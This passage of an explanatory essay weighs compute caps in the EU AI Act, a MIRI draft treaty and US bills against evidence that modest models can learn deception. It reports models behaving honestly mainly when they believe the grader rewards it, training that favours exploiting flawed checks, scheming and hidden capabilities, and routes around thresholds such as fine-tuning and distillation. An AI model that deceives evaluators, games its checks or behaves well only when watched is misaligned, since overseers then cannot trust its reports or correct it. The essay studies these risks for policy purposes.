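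The mechanism that Steele and colleagues found is hard to explain as a reaction to familiar stories, since a model that only recognised the Sally plot would not need a separate way to select between belief and reality. But the word "thinks" can also bias a model's predictions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues extracted the difference that the word makes to the internal state of OLMo 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model and one of those in which Steele and colleagues found their mechanism. When they added this difference to the model's internal state for passages without the word, its predictions shifted towards the character being mistaken, whether or not the character was. So a model can distinguish belief from reality internally, and a single word can still override the information about what a character saw.

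## Would a cap on training compute keep these abilities out of AI?

Any cap now under discussion would allow models that pass false-belief tests and can learn to deceive. It could still reduce the danger, because a deceiver that knows less and plans less well can do less harm. The biggest gap in a cap is that people can retrain existing capable models with little compute.

### Thresholds and caps in late 2026

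Existing laws use training compute to choose which models deserve more scrutiny, and do not prohibit large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions both this threshold and the one in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

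The EU began enforcing its rules for AI models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Other parts of the AI Act will not apply until 2028.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, has drafted a treaty with an actual cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three limits:

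- Above 10²² FLOP, a training run needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and an international body can monitor and pause it.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the US and China could start with smaller steps, such as telling each other about major training runs in advance.

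In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

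### The case for a cap

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, and if it turns out to be dangerous, it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and inspectors can check it because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make.

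Compute is also a rough guide to general ability. With the same algorithms and data quality, a model trained with more compute usually knows more and can do more. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high threshold doesn't affect anyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) emphasises this advantage.

A cap could be useful without preventing every worrying ability. MIRI aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues compare their cap to a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty still allowed tests of bombs about ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it made larger warheads harder to develop. Similarly, a cap could leave AI able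 to deceive people in some situations but keep it from becoming able to outwit them in general.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats this uncertainty as a reason to set the limit low, since a higher limit could allow a training run large enough to produce one.

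### The brain estimates beside the thresholds

The table puts the estimates from earlier sections on the same scale as the legal limits. The ranges for the raven and the child reflect uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs, and they exclude any computation attributed to evolution.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Raven at four months | 2.6 × 10²⁰ (2.6 × 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10²²) |
| MIRI draft, monitoring begins | 10²² |
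| MIRI draft, limit on further training of existing models | 10²³ |
| Child at four years | 1.3 × 10²³ (1.3 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²⁵) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI draft, limit on all training | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ |
| Former US reporting rule | 10²⁶ |

Training OLMo 2 13B, which distinguishes false beliefs from true ones fairly well, took less than half the compute that MIRI would allow and about 4% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft would permit a training run of that size if inspectors approved it. The middle estimate of the child's compute is even lower, and only the highest estimate exceeds the EU threshold.

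The figure for gpt-oss-120b matters more because it concerns strategic behaviour and not only stories. Højmark and colleagues trained this model to side with a user, a grader or a company's leadership. Its original training took about half as much compute as the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a cap at that level would permit a model that can learn to act on what it believes its grader wants. MIRI's limit would prohibit training such a model from scratch, but people could keep using the existing one.

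To keep out false-belief understanding altogether, a cap on models trained like OLMo 2 would have to be roughly 60 to 400 times below the EU threshold. OLMo 2 1B showed no clear improvement after 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, while OLMo 2 7B improved after 1.6 × 10²³, so the cap would have to be somewhere between those figures. Even then, it would prevent the ability only in models that pick it up from general text. A developer who rewarded the ability directly might produce a narrow version with less compute.

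### Weak points in the argument from small deceivers

The argument against relying on caps is based on abilities that researchers have observed in modest systems. A high cap will not prevent these abilities, but they may not be the ones that make an AI system dangerous.

A jay that moves its food has to mislead a rival that relies on its own eyes and memory. An AI system would have to mislead a trained auditor, who can run the same model a thousand times, compare copies with different beliefs, read its written reasoning and examine its internal states. This would probably require a good deal of knowledge about how audits work. A billion neurons are enough for a jay to mislead its rival, but that is weak evidence of how large a system must be to mislead an auditor.

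However, a model can deceive an auditor without understanding the auditor if training has already fitted its behaviour to the audit. Suppose a developer rewards answers that pass a particular check, and the check has a flaw. Training will then favour answers that exploit the flaw, just as selection favoured robots that kept their lights off near food. The trick should fail when the auditor checks in an unfamiliar way, so a small deceiver is most dangerous to an overseer who always uses the same test.

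Deception also does more damage when combined with other abilities. To steal money or sabotage a company's software, a model has to know how the relevant systems work, make a plan and recover when something goes wrong. A model that can only mislead people about where food is hidden is no threat. This is the best reply to the argument against caps, because broad knowledge and planning are more likely than narrow deception to depend on large training runs.

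The reply is weaker once capable models exist. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of them, and no treaty could recall the copies. MIRI's draft would therefore let people keep using these models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The models already have the broad knowledge, so someone would only have to add the training that favours deception. MIRI did not consider the leading models dangerous in the relevant sense when it chose its limits. Developers have since released much stronger ones, and the draft would let people keep using every model created before it took effect.

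The compute an ability requires can also fall as training methods improve. If the lowest estimate for the child is right, training OLMo 2 13B took about 300 times as much computation as a child's brain performs in four years. Current methods would then be very wasteful by comparison, which makes a cap more effective today but leaves a lot of room for methods that need less compute. Part of the difference may not be waste, though, because the child's brain starts with what evolution supplied.

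Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If this also applied to false-belief passages, an ability that took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP would fall below MIRI's monitoring threshold after

log(39) / log(3) ≈ 3.3 years

where 39 is the ratio of 3.9 × 10²³ to 10²². Progress can be more sudden, too. The same estimate credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a sevenfold saving by itself.

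For this reason MIRI's draft also restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a method very different from current ones might need far less compute, and that their agreement would not hold up if such a method succeeded. The brain shows that at least one such method exists, though researchers may not be close to finding it.

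### What a pretraining total leaves out

A model's pretraining total, the compute spent on learning to predict text, leaves out later training that can change its behaviour a great deal. Lu and colleagues' smallest model became much better at nested false-belief questions after reinforcement learning that took only about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100, a widely used AI chip, could do that much computation in about seven minutes at full speed, or less than two and a half hours at a twentieth of that speed. MIRI's limit on further training is 250,000 times the compute used in that reinforcement learning.

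The model in that example was trained to answer questions, and training one to deceive skilled people might take much more compute. But even ten thousand times as much would be 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, still below the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, creates a similar gap. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 billion tokens of answers, and an existing model with 7 billion parameters learns from them. At 2 operations per parameter to write a token and 6 to learn from it, the total is

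2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ + 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about a quarter of MIRI's monitoring threshold. The small model benefits from the compute used to train the large one, but the total doesn't include that compute. How much the small model would learn depends on the answers. If they covered only one kind of task, it might learn a skill as narrow as the one in Lu's models.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, support thresholds but identify four ways around them. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse it through methods such as distillation, enlarge it, or use more compute when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to this last kind of compute, called inference. Yet writing out its reasoning can improve a model's answers about false beliefs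 without further training, as it did for Claude.

Some rules do count the later steps. The EU threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. MIRI's draft treaty defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It always applies the stricter limit of 10²³ to training a model that existed before the treaty. But that limit is for each run, so negotiators would also need to decide how to add up a series of smaller runs.

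Distillation is harder to count fairly. If a law added the large model's training compute to the small one's total, almost any new model would have to count compute from several others, because so much text online now comes from AI. Enforcement is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that existing rules include no independent technical way to verify developers' reported compute, or to detect when they have used distillation or fine-tuning to avoid a threshold.

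### Rules on training objectives

If training pressure matters more than model size, an alternative to a compute cap is to regulate that pressure. A law could prohibit developers from rewarding a model for misleading its users or evaluators, and require them to disclose what their graders reward. MIRI's draft contains some of the provisions this would need. For any training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to hand over all its training code and give inspectors access to the data beforehand, and could use only approved techniques.

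A reward can favour deception without mentioning it. The simulated robots earned points for feeding, not for hiding food, but they evolved to hide it. A reward for finishing tasks can likewise favour breaking promises if the model finishes more tasks that way and the grader doesn't notice. An inspector would have to predict what behaviour a reward will produce in a particular environment, which often can't be done just by reading the code.

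A law on training objectives would also need exceptions. Researchers deliberately train models to deceive or to please a grader so that they can study the result, and a model that plays poker has to bluff. Narrow training can take so little compute that inspectors could never watch everyone who does it. The law would mainly affect large developers, whose reward systems may be the most important ones to get right.

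### Bills that name traits

The Sanders–Casar bill combines its compute threshold with a ban on certain traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An advantage of banning traits is that a developer could not escape the ban by training a dangerous model with less compute.

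But "the capacity to deceive humans" is too broad. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie if asked, and even a dog can deceive its owner by faking a limp. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

A better definition would separate what a model can do when asked from what it does without being asked. It could also cover only strategic deception, banning models that misled their operators without being told to and adjusted their behavior to what the operators could see or knew. Regulators would then need evidence from experiments like those on ravens and apes. Psychologists dispute the results of those experiments, and companies would similarly challenge the regulators' evidence in court.

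Developers could not simply remove theory of mind from their models, because useful work depends on it too. A model that tutors has to notice what a student wrongly believes, and it would use much the same ability to exploit the mistake. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, proposes that a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting commands to shut down. Training a model not to use such a capability may be more realistic, but someone would then have to check whether the training worked.

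### Tests for the behaviour itself

Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the government test advanced models. According to Congress Docket, it applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists "scheming behavior" among the incidents to watch for. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes scheming as deceiving human operators or hiding true capabilities. This behavior is closely related to strategic deception, but the bill's compute threshold is 20 times the figure for gpt-oss-120b.

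Testing behaviour avoids having to guess what a given amount of compute or a given reward will produce, but a model capable of strategic deception may behave well because it is being tested. The late version of o3, for example, was honest mainly when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. Evaluators therefore need to vary what a model believes about the test and compare the results, as Højmark and colleagues did by training two copies on opposite documents. That requires permission to retrain the model as well as to question it.

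Tests also come after at least some training, which is MIRI's main reason for preferring a cap. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing checkpoints during training, as MIRI's draft would allow, but a negative result is still weak evidence. ManyBabies 2 failed to detect an ability that toddlers seem to have, and a test of a language model can also miss an ability that the model has.

Regulators also lack staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will capture more models every year, at an increasing rate. Compute is an easy way to decide which of them to test first. But gpt-oss-120b falls below all the thresholds now in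 force, so regulators looking for strategic deception would also have to test some smaller models, selected according to what their training rewarded.
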